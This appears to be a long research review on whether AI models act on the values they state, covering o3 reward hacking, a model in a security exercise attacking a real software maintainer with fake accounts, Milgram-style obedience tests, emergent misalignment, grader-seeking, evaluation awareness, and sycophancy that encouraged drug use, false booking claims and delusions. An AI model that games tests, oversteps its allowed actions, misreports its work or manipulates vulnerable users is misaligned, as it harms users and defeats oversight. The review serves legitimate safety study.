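A proper test would begin with new human data, because the existing surveys have no questions about force. Researchers could write ordinary planning documents, each with a dozen measures, and hide one questionable measure in each list. In one document, a warehouse company that wants a happier night shift might propose better lighting, longer breaks, a new shift pattern and, sixth on the list, a compound in the ventilation that "supports a settled mood" by acting on the brain's reward system. The document wouldn't mention bliss, consent or philosophy.

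Each document would come in sixteen versions, one for every combination of four yes-or-no differences: whether the workers know about the compound, whether they can opt out, whether it dulls their awareness of their surroundings, and whether the effect wears off after the shift. Comparing the versions would show what the objection depends on. If people strongly object when workers can't opt out, but a model reacts only to the dulled awareness, then the model has learned the wrong lesson from Nozick, even if it discusses him well.

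Twenty settings, from warehouses to schools and care homes, would make 320 documents. If 200 people judged each one, the estimated share who object would be accurate to within about seven percentage points. This would take 64,000 judgments, sixteen from each of 4,000 people, and nobody would see two versions of the same document. The participants should include older people, patients and people from several countries, since most of the experience machine studies used students. Researchers would need to keep the documents private so that the next models aren't trained on them.

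The models would then answer two questions about every document, in separate conversations: what share of the people affected would object to each measure if they understood it, and should the plan go ahead as written? The first question measures knowledge of human attitudes. It asks for a share because a model could predict the majority view correctly and still misjudge how many people disagree. For example, a model that always predicted 15 percent acceptance would match the majority in three of five survey results from the table (10, 16, 29, 53 and 54.5 percent). But its predictions would be off by 19.5 percentage points on average, with the largest errors where opinion is most evenly divided.

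The set also needs plans that people would accept. Otherwise, a model could reject every forced plan by objecting to anything that affects the brain, and that model would be useless in a hospital. So some documents should propose an anesthetic for a patient who has agreed to it, or an antidepressant for someone who asked for help. Others should be hard for anyone to judge. For example, many towns add fluoride to drinking water to protect people's teeth, which gives everyone a treatment that some of them don't want. A good judge would notice how this resembles the drugged water supply and how it differs, and would expect people to disagree about it.

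Researchers would repeat each conversation many times, varying the wording and the order of the measures. If a model rejected the forced measure in all of 300 independent trials, they could be 95 percent confident that its error rate on such cases was below about 1 percent. That limit is far lower than any they could set from four votes, but a system that reviewed 10,000 such plans a year might still let through up to a hundred of them.

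Running the test on the pretrained network as well as the finished assistant would help to show where a correct answer comes from. A pretrained network doesn't answer questions reliably, but researchers can give it the document followed by the opening of a worker's letter to the union, and see how it continues the letter. If its continuations show a wide range of reactions, but the assistant says that every worker would be outraged, then post-training has probably oversimplified what the model knew.

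In the other comparison, the questioner would sometimes ask the model how the workers will feel after a year of breathing the compound, since De Brigard's results suggest that many would want to keep it, and then ask whether that makes the original decision acceptable. In other conversations, the questioner would first argue that people's objections are only status quo bias, citing the survey figures. A model might correctly predict that the workers will be content after a year, accept that some of their original reluctance was bias, and still refuse to approve the compound because nobody had asked them. That response would be much stronger evidence than another rejection of the experience machine.

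## Whether a model's stated values govern its actions

A model could answer every question in that test correctly and still release the compound if a company put it in charge of the night shift and scored it on morale. Nobody has run that experiment, but researchers have compared what models label as wrong with what the same models do during a task. Most of these comparisons come from programming and computer security, where developers train models heavily and can check afterwards what the model did.

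### Cheating on programming tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, gave OpenAI's o3 and other models automatically scored programming tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how some of them ignored the task and sought a high score in ways the designers didn't intend, which is called reward hacking. When o3 had to write a fast program for a standard calculation, it wrote one that found the correct answer in the scoring program's memory and returned that. It also disabled a step that the timer depended on, so the program appeared to finish almost instantly.

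METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan fitted the user's intention, and o3 answered no every time. On some other tasks it reliably answered yes, so it didn't always recognize its own cheating.

In METR's tests, o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on one large set of tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on a second set, where the model could read the whole scoring program, and on one task it happened in every run. METR also tried asking o3 not to cheat, and MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces some of the results. With the original instructions, o3 planned to cheat in 16 of 20 runs. When METR asked it to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended, it planned to cheat in 19 of 20. The difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that asking helped. When METR presented the task as helping scientists whose research had real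 consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs.

A charitable explanation is that o3 treated the tasks as a game in which finding a loophole counts as skill. METR acknowledged this possibility and expected o3 to notice that the story about the scientists was contrived. People who took METR's tests were paid for high scores, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a comparable way.

METR's explanation was that its tests resemble the part of training in which a program rewards high scores more than the part in which developers teach a model to respect people's intentions. A model could learn to respect those intentions in conversation but pursue high scores regardless of them when working on tasks. If someone asked how it behaves, it would then describe what it had learned in conversation.

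### An attack the model called harmful

Fooling a scoring program doesn't hurt anyone, but one model has acted in ways that could. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 an exercise in breaking into a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that this did no real-world harm.

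The model had called the maintainer a "persona," as if the maintainer were part of the exercise. If it had good reason to believe that, the incident would be a case of mistaken identity. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the situation with different information.

When a model runs out of room for the record of its work during a long task, the software around it replaces the record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and corrected wording that described real people as simulated. They then added as many as sixteen clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. They let the model continue from each version for up to 50 turns, while another program simulated replies from websites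 so that nothing reached the outside world. Separately, they asked the model direct questions at the same point in the task.

Once the researchers had added about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. It gave this answer more often as they added more, but it didn't attack any less. With all sixteen clarifications, it continued the attack in 25 out of 25 runs. A model that attacked less than about 89 percent of the time would have had under a 5 percent chance of doing that.

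A direct order worked much better. When the researchers also added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12 percent). This suggests that an explicit prohibition can restrain a model when information about the victim does not.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including two from OpenAI, often continued the attack in conditions where they answered that it would harm real people. But when the researchers asked instead whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5 and two other Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, showed a clear gap between answers and actions. For the other three of the six, the words "harm" and "real people" may have prompted a cautious answer that didn't reflect a settled view of the maintainer.

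The models also wrote out reasoning before they acted. Depending on the model, this reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems in 11 to 57 percent of the runs in which the model attacked. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad arguments that the maintainer was not. For example, it cited a project file for an AI coding assistant, though plenty of human programmers use such assistants. The researchers listed fifteen kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and called this motivated reasoning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had named the same problem in August, along with a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

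In one of its bad arguments, the model reasoned that responsible designers would never point an exercise at a stranger, so this maintainer couldn't be a stranger. The premise is ethically sound, but the model used it as a reason to continue the attack. An AI running the nursing home could similarly argue that no decent manager would allow a drug in the tea without the residents' consent, so they must have consented.

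The results also give optimists some support. Suppose a second copy of Mythos 5 could stop the first, and its only job was to answer whether the next step would harm a real person. Given enough clarifications, it would have stopped most of the attacks, but without them it would usually have let the attacks through. Its answers might also have worsened over time. When the researchers repeated their question after every turn, Mythos 5 answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, although all sixteen clarifications were still in place. A judge therefore needs facts that don't come from the model it is checking. In a separate incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably have missed the bad behavior because the model's reasoning made it look acceptable.

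### Small steps to the last button

In Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiment, an experimenter told participants to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks, and 65 percent continued to the maximum. *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment* (Pihlakas and Dagohoy, 2026) put eleven language models in the participant's place. On each turn, the model could press the next of twelve buttons or refuse. The messages from the experimenter and the person receiving the shocks were prewritten. When a model refused, the experimenter responded with up to five increasingly insistent demands.

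Each model went through 30 trials in each of eight versions of the experiment, for a total of 2,640 runs. Models gave the final shock in 800 of them, or 30 percent. Three models accounted for 615 of the 800, and one, Kimi-K2.5, never gave the final shock. In the version closest to Milgram's, models gave it in about 20 percent of runs, making them considerably less obedient than his participants. Some models kept pressing the buttons while expressing distress, as Milgram's participants had.

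In half the versions, the software deleted the model's comments from the record the model saw on later turns and kept only the words for "pressed" and "refused." Final shocks rose from 330 to 470 per 1,320 runs. With no other pressure added, DeepSeek-V3 gave the final shock in 18 of 30 trials when the software deleted its comments and in none when the software kept them. Perhaps rereading its own objections helped the model refuse. Real agent systems often trim their records this way to save money and space.

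The models also tended to refuse in the wrong format. The software treated these refusals as errors and prompted the model again, and sometimes the model then complied. A judge at the nursing home could fail in the same way. If it wrote a thoughtful paragraph about consent where the software expected "approve" or "reject," the software would prompt it again, and it might then approve the tea.

These were openly available models, several of them small, and they may have recognized a famous experiment or treated it as fiction. But the pattern resembles the drift Christiano worried about, since each press is only slightly worse than the one before. A model that would refuse to press button twelve at the start may press it after pressing the first eleven.

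### Bad code and broad harm

Other experiments tested how changing a model's training affects the rest of its behavior. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security holes and didn't mention them. The examples had nothing to do with how AI should treat people. Yet when the researchers asked unrelated questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave almost none. In some answers, the retrained model recommended that AI enslave humanity.

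In a control experiment, the user in each training example asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant supplied the same sort of code, but the model trained on these examples did not become hostile. The security holes alone therefore don't explain the change. It seems to have mattered that the assistant in the original examples was secretly harming its user.

If bad behaviors tend to occur together, good ones may too, and developers could improve a model's conduct in situations they can't test by training it in situations they can. OpenAI tried this in 2026 by rewarding a model for traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, and reported broad improvements. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on a small open model. Its behavior improved in areas the training didn't cover, and it became harder to talk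 into playing a bad character. They got much weaker results with other models, perhaps because their training data wasn't good enough or because newer models had less room to improve.

The other reading is that a model can use its knowledge of human values to act for or against them. GPT-4o still knew what people care about after learning to write insecure code, and it needed that knowledge to produce answers that would appall them. On this reading, a small amount of later training can change which of the many characters learned in pretraining a model plays.

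Both readings can be true, and together they make ordinary training more important for wireheading. If good behaviors are learned together, teaching a model to respect a resident who doesn't want to go to bed at nine might also affect what it does with the tea. Likewise, a company that rewarded its model for quietly working around small refusals might teach it to work around more serious ones.

### Training toward the grader

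Developers mostly train models to raise scores. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied how this changes a model over time. They examined versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved at four points during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well. This run included no safety training.

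When a grader rewards exactly what users want, a model that serves the users behaves just like one that serves the grader. To tell the two apart, the researchers gave the models false beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles and memos in which the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. They trained a second copy to believe the reverse. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete their programming task only by breaking that promise.

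| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader wanted the task finished | Broke the promise, believing the grader wanted honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The version from later in training was more honest than the earlier one when it believed the grader valued honesty, and far less honest when it believed the opposite. The same pattern appeared in a task that gave models an incentive to falsify reports. The researchers also tested harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, models on average sided with the grader more as training went on, while conflicts between other authorities, such as users and company leaders, changed their behavior much less. But two of the four main tests gave mixed results, and the researchers don't know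 why.

The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) found no such effect in a similar experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Perhaps the effect requires more reinforcement learning than Olmo received, or depends on something specific to o3.

A model that reasons about its grader doesn't necessarily cheat. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that sees a way to fake a passing result but does the work properly because it expects a grader to catch the fake.

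There is also some theory about why such traits spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe natural selection. In a simple case it is

change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, s),

where s measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive when the two tend to be high together. Suppose 20 percent of a model's answers show signs of playing to the grader. If one training step makes each of those answers 1.3 times as likely and every other answer 0.925 times as likely, their share rises to 0.2 × 1.3 = 26 percent. The covariance is 0.06, exactly the increase.

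A trait can spread during training without earning any reward itself if it happens to occur in answers that score well for other reasons, just as a useless gene can spread by sitting next to a useful one. In a small simulation, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* kept the rewards fixed and changed only which answers showed the trait. The trait's frequency followed a different course each time, even though the reward followed the same one.

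Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a related framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. Working out what the grader wants is useful in every environment, unlike a trick for passing one kind of test. If so, developers can't rely on variety to cure bad habits. But trying to help the person who set the task can also work in many environments if the graders are good, so we can't tell from the prediction alone which of the two strategies training will favor.

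### Newer models and suspected tests

The most hopeful evidence is that some newer models behave much better. Besides replaying the incident, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated security exercises and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. When a model didn't carry this out, they recorded the main reason stated in its reasoning.

| Model | Share of runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for not going through with it |
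|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the exercise |

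Anthropic's figures fall steeply after Mythos 5, and the reasons behind them change too. OpenAI's figures rise with each model. GPT-5.5 has a perfect score, but mainly because it ran into difficulties, so the score offers little reassurance about what it would do if the attack were easier.

The replay of the July incident showed the same contrast between Anthropic's older and newer models. Opus 5.5 never continued the attack, with or without clarifications, while Mythos 5 continued it even with all sixteen.

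These improvements are hard to interpret because the newer models also suspect more often that they are being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 percent of the Institute's simulated exercises, and later Anthropic models raised it far more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the Institute disagree about whether better training or this suspicion explains the improvement.

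Suppose Mythos 5.1 were just as willing to attack as Mythos 5, but never attacked when it suspected an alignment test. For this to explain the drop in the attack rate from 60 percent to 0.3 percent, it would have to suspect a test in more than 99 percent of runs. That share is high but possible, since a model can suspect a test without writing so in its reasoning.

Anthropic examines a model's internal activity for signs that it suspects a test but hasn't written so. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice in 43 percent of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. The post criticizes Anthropic for giving little indication of whether this awareness made the model's behavior better or worse, or by how much.

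A model that thinks someone is grading its ethics has a reason to behave well, while one that thinks nothing around it is real may see no harm in attacking. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of the simulated exercises that the results it was getting were fabricated. Its 32 percent attack rate may therefore overstate how often it would attack on the real internet, although the attacks still went beyond its instructions. Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that a real person was fabricated.

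Developers may also be able to improve a model's conduct before post-training begins. Tice and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) trained models from scratch on text with varying amounts of writing about AI. Adding invented documents in which AI behaves well reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 45 to 9 percent, while adding documents in which AI behaves badly increased it. Post-training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. The researchers tested how models responded to described situations, so the results are better evidence about stated values than about conduct. But the promise experiment shows that documents can change conduct too, at least when they describe what the grader rewards.

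### From hacking to happiness

These experiments are relevant because a happiness score could put a model in much the same position as Mythos 5, although none of them gave a model the chance to drug anyone. Suppose the nursing home's AI has a target of 90 for resident satisfaction. The garden and the choir have raised the score to 74, nothing else is working, and the AI can place orders with the pharmacy. Drugging the residents would be an effective way to raise the score, even though the AI would condemn it if asked.

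Models would probably fail less often in the nursing home than in the security tests. The tests involved breaking into computers, so attacking one more computer was close to the assigned work, and the safeguards were off. Models aren't trained on thousands of tasks that reward sedating people. Drugging a resident is also much more obviously wrong than submitting bad code to a stranger's project. The 60 percent rate for Mythos 5 is therefore not an estimate of how often a model would secretly give a resident a euphoric.

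The optimistic argument requires a model's judgments to control its actions during long tasks, but even in very capable models they sometimes don't. The evidence from Mythos 5 also casts doubt on the view that only subtle failures remain. The model took many small steps, but it also went ahead with an attack that it would call harmful if asked. Such failures aren't inevitable, since newer models show low rates of them.

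Researchers could adapt the Institute's method to test this directly. They would put a model in charge of a simulated nursing home, let it work until the satisfaction score stopped rising, and then add clarifications to its summary one at a time: the residents don't know about the euphoric, two of them have refused sedatives before, and a daughter has asked in writing that her father receive no new drugs. At each stage, the researchers would ask one copy of the model whether the order was acceptable and let another keep working. If the working copy stopped placing the orders at about the point where the other copy began calling them unacceptable, that would be evidence that the model's values were governing its actions.

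## Systems trained to please their users

The existing system most like the happiness maximizer is a chatbot that learns from human writing what is good for people and is then trained partly on whether users like its answers. OpenAI released such a model to hundreds of millions of people in April 2025 and withdrew it within days.

### How a rating becomes a reward

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to check her plan to quit her job and open a café with borrowed money. One possible answer works through the rent and warns that the café will fail with fewer than 90 customers a day. Another contains the same arithmetic, but it begins by calling the plan brave and leaves the warning to the last line. The model that developers train to predict people's ratings, called a reward model, gives each answer a score, r. The usual method looks for scores that come as close as possible to satisfying

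P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If 55 percent of raters prefer a flattering answer to a frank one, the flattering answer's score is higher by ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2. When developers train the chatbot toward high scores, they often add a penalty, of strength β, for moving far from the original model. The model that best balances score against this penalty multiplies the original odds of the flattering answer over the frank one by e^(0.2/β). If β is 0.1, the factor is about 7.4, so a model that wrote the two answers equally often before training will write the flattering one 88 percent of the time, though only 55 percent of raters preferred it.

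These systems might lean toward flattery for ordinary reasons. Once a chatbot's answers are mostly correct and clear, making them more useful is hard, and a rater may not notice the improvement. The woman won't know for a year whether the warning about her café was worth having, but she rates the answer in a few seconds, and praise pleases her immediately. A paid rater with no stake in the café might prefer the frank version, but the woman is rating a judgment of her own plan.

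Companies combine several signals of this kind. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it considers whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and consistent with its Model Spec, and whether users like them. The weight of each signal affects how the finished model behaves. Suppose a frank answer scores 5 on user approval and 8 on everything else, while a flattering one scores 9 on approval and 6 on everything else. If approval counts for a fifth of the total, the frank answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If it counts for two fifths, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8, even if nobody decided that flattery is good.

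### GPT-4o in April 2025

On April 24, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI said the new version flattered users and was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays a Bloomberg report that when a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, ChatGPT wrote them.

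OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a second explanation, published on May 2, it said the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse.

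OpenAI called this an early assessment, and neither account describes a model trained with everything except the thumbs data, so outsiders can't tell how much that data contributed. The system prompt may have contributed too. *AI-Induced Psychosis*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reproduces the April 25 version, which included the instruction to "try to match the user's vibe".

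Before the release, some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. Its results on OpenAI's standard tests looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new model and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against these results and released the model, a decision it later called wrong. User approval therefore outweighed better judgment in both the model's training and the decision to release it.

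By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The new prompt instructed ChatGPT to be direct and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Such an instruction can help only if the model can already distinguish flattery from help.

OpenAI has since changed how it approves models. It promised to let behavioral problems block a release even when A/B test results look good, to add tests for sycophancy, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. In its announcement of GPT-5, which *AI-Induced Psychosis* quotes, the company reported that sycophantic replies to prompts designed to provoke them had fallen from 14.5 percent to less than 6 percent. It added that reducing sycophancy can sometimes reduce user satisfaction.

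OpenAI also said it would change how it uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with the café, since the woman will eventually find out about the rent. It would help less in the lightly medicated town, where residents stay satisfied for years.

### The susceptible two percent

Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when a model's main reward is user approval (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave the feedback. The researchers trained the model on conversations with especially good or bad feedback, let it talk to more simulated users, and repeated the process until satisfaction stopped rising.

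In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to go back to drugs, or to steal or hurt someone, and gave good feedback if it supported them. In another, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking software failed and the user couldn't see the failure. Within a few rounds of training, the therapist encouraged the drug use and the booking assistant claimed that it had bought the ticket. When users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, the model learned to leave out the drawbacks.

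Real people seeking therapy often value hard truths, so the researchers next made most of the therapist's users respond well to good advice. Only 2 percent, whose background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist, still rewarded encouragement. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users and gave everyone else proper advice. The result held even when the descriptions didn't say that the users were gullible. In April 2025, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and 2 percent of them would have been ten million.

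Encouraging everyone would lose the approval of the 98 percent, and encouraging nobody would lose that of the rest, so a model gets the most reward by telling the two groups apart and targeting the second. The model needed knowledge of people to find the users it could exploit, whereas the optimistic view holds that such knowledge protects people.

The model trained with 2 percent susceptible users scored about the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Williams and colleagues also mixed ordinary safety data into the training data, up to three quarters of the total. This improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm. When they had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training, the booking assistant stopped lying about tickets but began to discourage people from traveling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to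 visit New York in such weather. In its written reasoning, the therapy assistant nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing.

The study's main weakness is that its users were simulated. The researchers called their smoking scenario unrealistic, and their largest model had only 27 billion parameters. They argued that the result matters if even a small fraction of real users give such feedback. Testing that directly would mean repeatedly releasing a model that might learn to harm people, and no one seems to have published a replication of the targeting result with real users.

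The closest later test comes from Meta. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, gave 14 finished models 3,298 messages that invited them to agree when they shouldn't. Putting a profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation with a different person also raised it, so the models were not simply adapting to the current user. This shows that personal information makes models more agreeable, but it doesn't show that they single out vulnerable users.

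### Where the flattery comes from

Meta's researchers also checked whether people prefer agreement, using three large datasets in which people chose between answers. The lean in the table is the share of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one.

| Collection | Who chose | Lean toward agreement | Lean when the user made an invalid moral claim |
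|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, as if they had written the request | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

People's overall preference for agreeable answers is weak, and much of it is harmless because they often chose answers that agreed with users who were right. Excluding ties, they chose the more agreeable answer about 59 percent of the time in the first two collections, close to the 55 percent in the café example. The figure of 23.4 is worrying because it means that Chatbot Arena voters, who are the most like people clicking thumbs up or down in ChatGPT, leaned toward answers that supported a bad moral claim.

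A model can be sycophantic before anyone trains it on preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models at each stage of training. After learning from example answers, the models were already at least 92 percent as sycophantic as they would be after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Even the pretrained networks abandoned correct answers under pressure in 59 to 78 percent of cases, more often than the finished models did.

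Part of the disagreement over where sycophancy starts may come from the tests. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that counting changed answers doesn't separate how strongly a claim sways a model from how firmly the model held its first answer. Yang and colleagues also studied models trained on fixed, published datasets rather than on clicks from people discussing their own lives, so their results don't rule out the thumbs-up signal as a cause of sycophancy in GPT-4o. But the results do complicate the optimistic argument. Human writing is full of tact, encouragement and people agreeing with whoever is upset, and a network that learns human values from it probably learns those habits as well.

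### Encouraging delusions

A flattering answer does more damage when the user is losing touch with reality. *AI-Induced Psychosis* cites a case from Futurism in which ChatGPT persuaded a woman who had been managing schizophrenia that her diagnosis was wrong and that she should stop her medication. The essay points out that ChatGPT and Claude readily agree that nobody should push people toward psychosis, and can explain how to avoid it. It compares them to a man, John, who says that flattering a friend on the edge of psychosis is dangerous, then tells such friends they are geniuses uncovering the secrets of the universe. Nobody would want to give John much power, even if most of his conversations were harmless.

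The essay relies on news reports and gives no controlled comparison between what a model says in general and what it does with a particular user, though one of its cases comes close. A chatbot led a man named Allan Brooks into delusions, and he recovered partly by consulting a second chatbot, which had not been part of the earlier conversation and quickly and correctly called the first one's claims baseless. Journalists at the *New York Times* then tested whether the second chatbot could end up behaving like the first over a long conversation, and it did.

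A long conversation can also distort a model's answer to a direct question. eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* describes a man who believed that restaurant receipts contained secret messages. ChatGPT allegedly supported his suspicions and, when he asked about his mental state, rated his risk of delusion as close to zero. John gives the right answer when asked, so this failure is more like that of Mythos 5, whose answers about the maintainer also got worse as its task went on.

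To measure this behavior, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used 589 excerpts from the real chats of 18 people who had suffered delusions and other psychological harm. Newer models wrote the chatbot's next reply at each point, and another model checked the replies for signs of harm. The original replies showed delusional behavior, such as endorsing the user's false beliefs, 86.2 percent of the time, but the researchers had deliberately picked bad conversations. A fairer baseline is GPT-4o's rate when it answered the same messages again, which was 50.3 percent. The rate was 15.6 percent for GPT-5.4 and 64.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

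Developers can therefore reduce the problem a great deal, but every model showed some of these behaviors, and newer models weren't always better. Longer conversation histories made several of the behaviors worse. With 350 earlier messages added, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm in users expressing suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent. Improvement can also be partial within a single reply. A person rating GPT-5 for *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) wrote that it "redirected the user and reinforced its delusion in one sentence".

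Training on approval may not be the main cause of these cases. A model that has learned to continue text might go along with a delusion because the conversation has become a story about a prophet, even if it was never rewarded for pleasing people. The effect of longer histories fits this explanation well. Under either explanation, knowing that delusions are dangerous didn't reliably stop the models from encouraging them.

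### How common it is now

Anthropic used an automatic classifier to measure sycophancy in real conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent of these conversations overall, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. The programmer Simon Willison quoted these findings in May 2026. In both areas the user is often the only source of facts, and even a tactful friend might not disagree with them.

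Other tests give much higher figures because they look for different things. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* cites a study in which 11 models protected users' self-image more than human advisers did, by an average of 45 percentage points. In 48 percent of moral conflicts, the models supported whichever side the user took, so their answer to one side or the other was very likely wrong. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites another study, in which asking "are you sure?" changed 46 percent of answers across ten models. Some of those changes may reflect uncertainty, since people also begin to doubt an answer when they are asked the same question twice.

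### Companions and loneliness

Many young people now use chatbots for company. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 68 percent had asked AI for advice and 33 percent had used it as a companion. About 93 percent had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those who used AI as a companion must have had one too.

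Survey respondents who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. The researchers cautioned that this could be because lonely people turn to AI, because AI affects their social lives, or because something else explains both. The survey can't distinguish these possibilities.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, tested the effects of general AI use by randomly assigning 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by a tenth of a standard deviation, a small effect, and saw more people in person. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the experiment ended, among the 442 participants who answered again. Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues things they would normally have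 asked AI.

About 84 percent of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, so we can't infer from the experiment how AI companions affect people. The effect it found doesn't seem to depend on flattery. A man who asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg instead of phoning his mother may get an excellent answer and click thumbs-up, but his rating doesn't record the missed call. Zhao and colleagues found no significant change in participants' emotional state or broader wellbeing, so even an AI that tracked its users' moods for those two weeks might have found nothing to correct.

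### How close the comparison is

GPT-4o was not a happiness maximizer. As far as anyone knows, it had no plan to make people feel good, and it could affect them only through what it wrote. Training had made pleasing answers more likely, and changing the mix of rewards made them less likely again. Unlike someone in a bliss loop, a user who disliked the flattery could close the window or try another company's chatbot.

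The flattery also became known through sources outside the reward. People complained publicly, newspapers reported it, and OpenAI's staff could read the model's responses. Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump failed partly because its user couldn't reach the regret button, whereas in April 2025 hundreds of millions of people could still complain and the model had no way to stop them.

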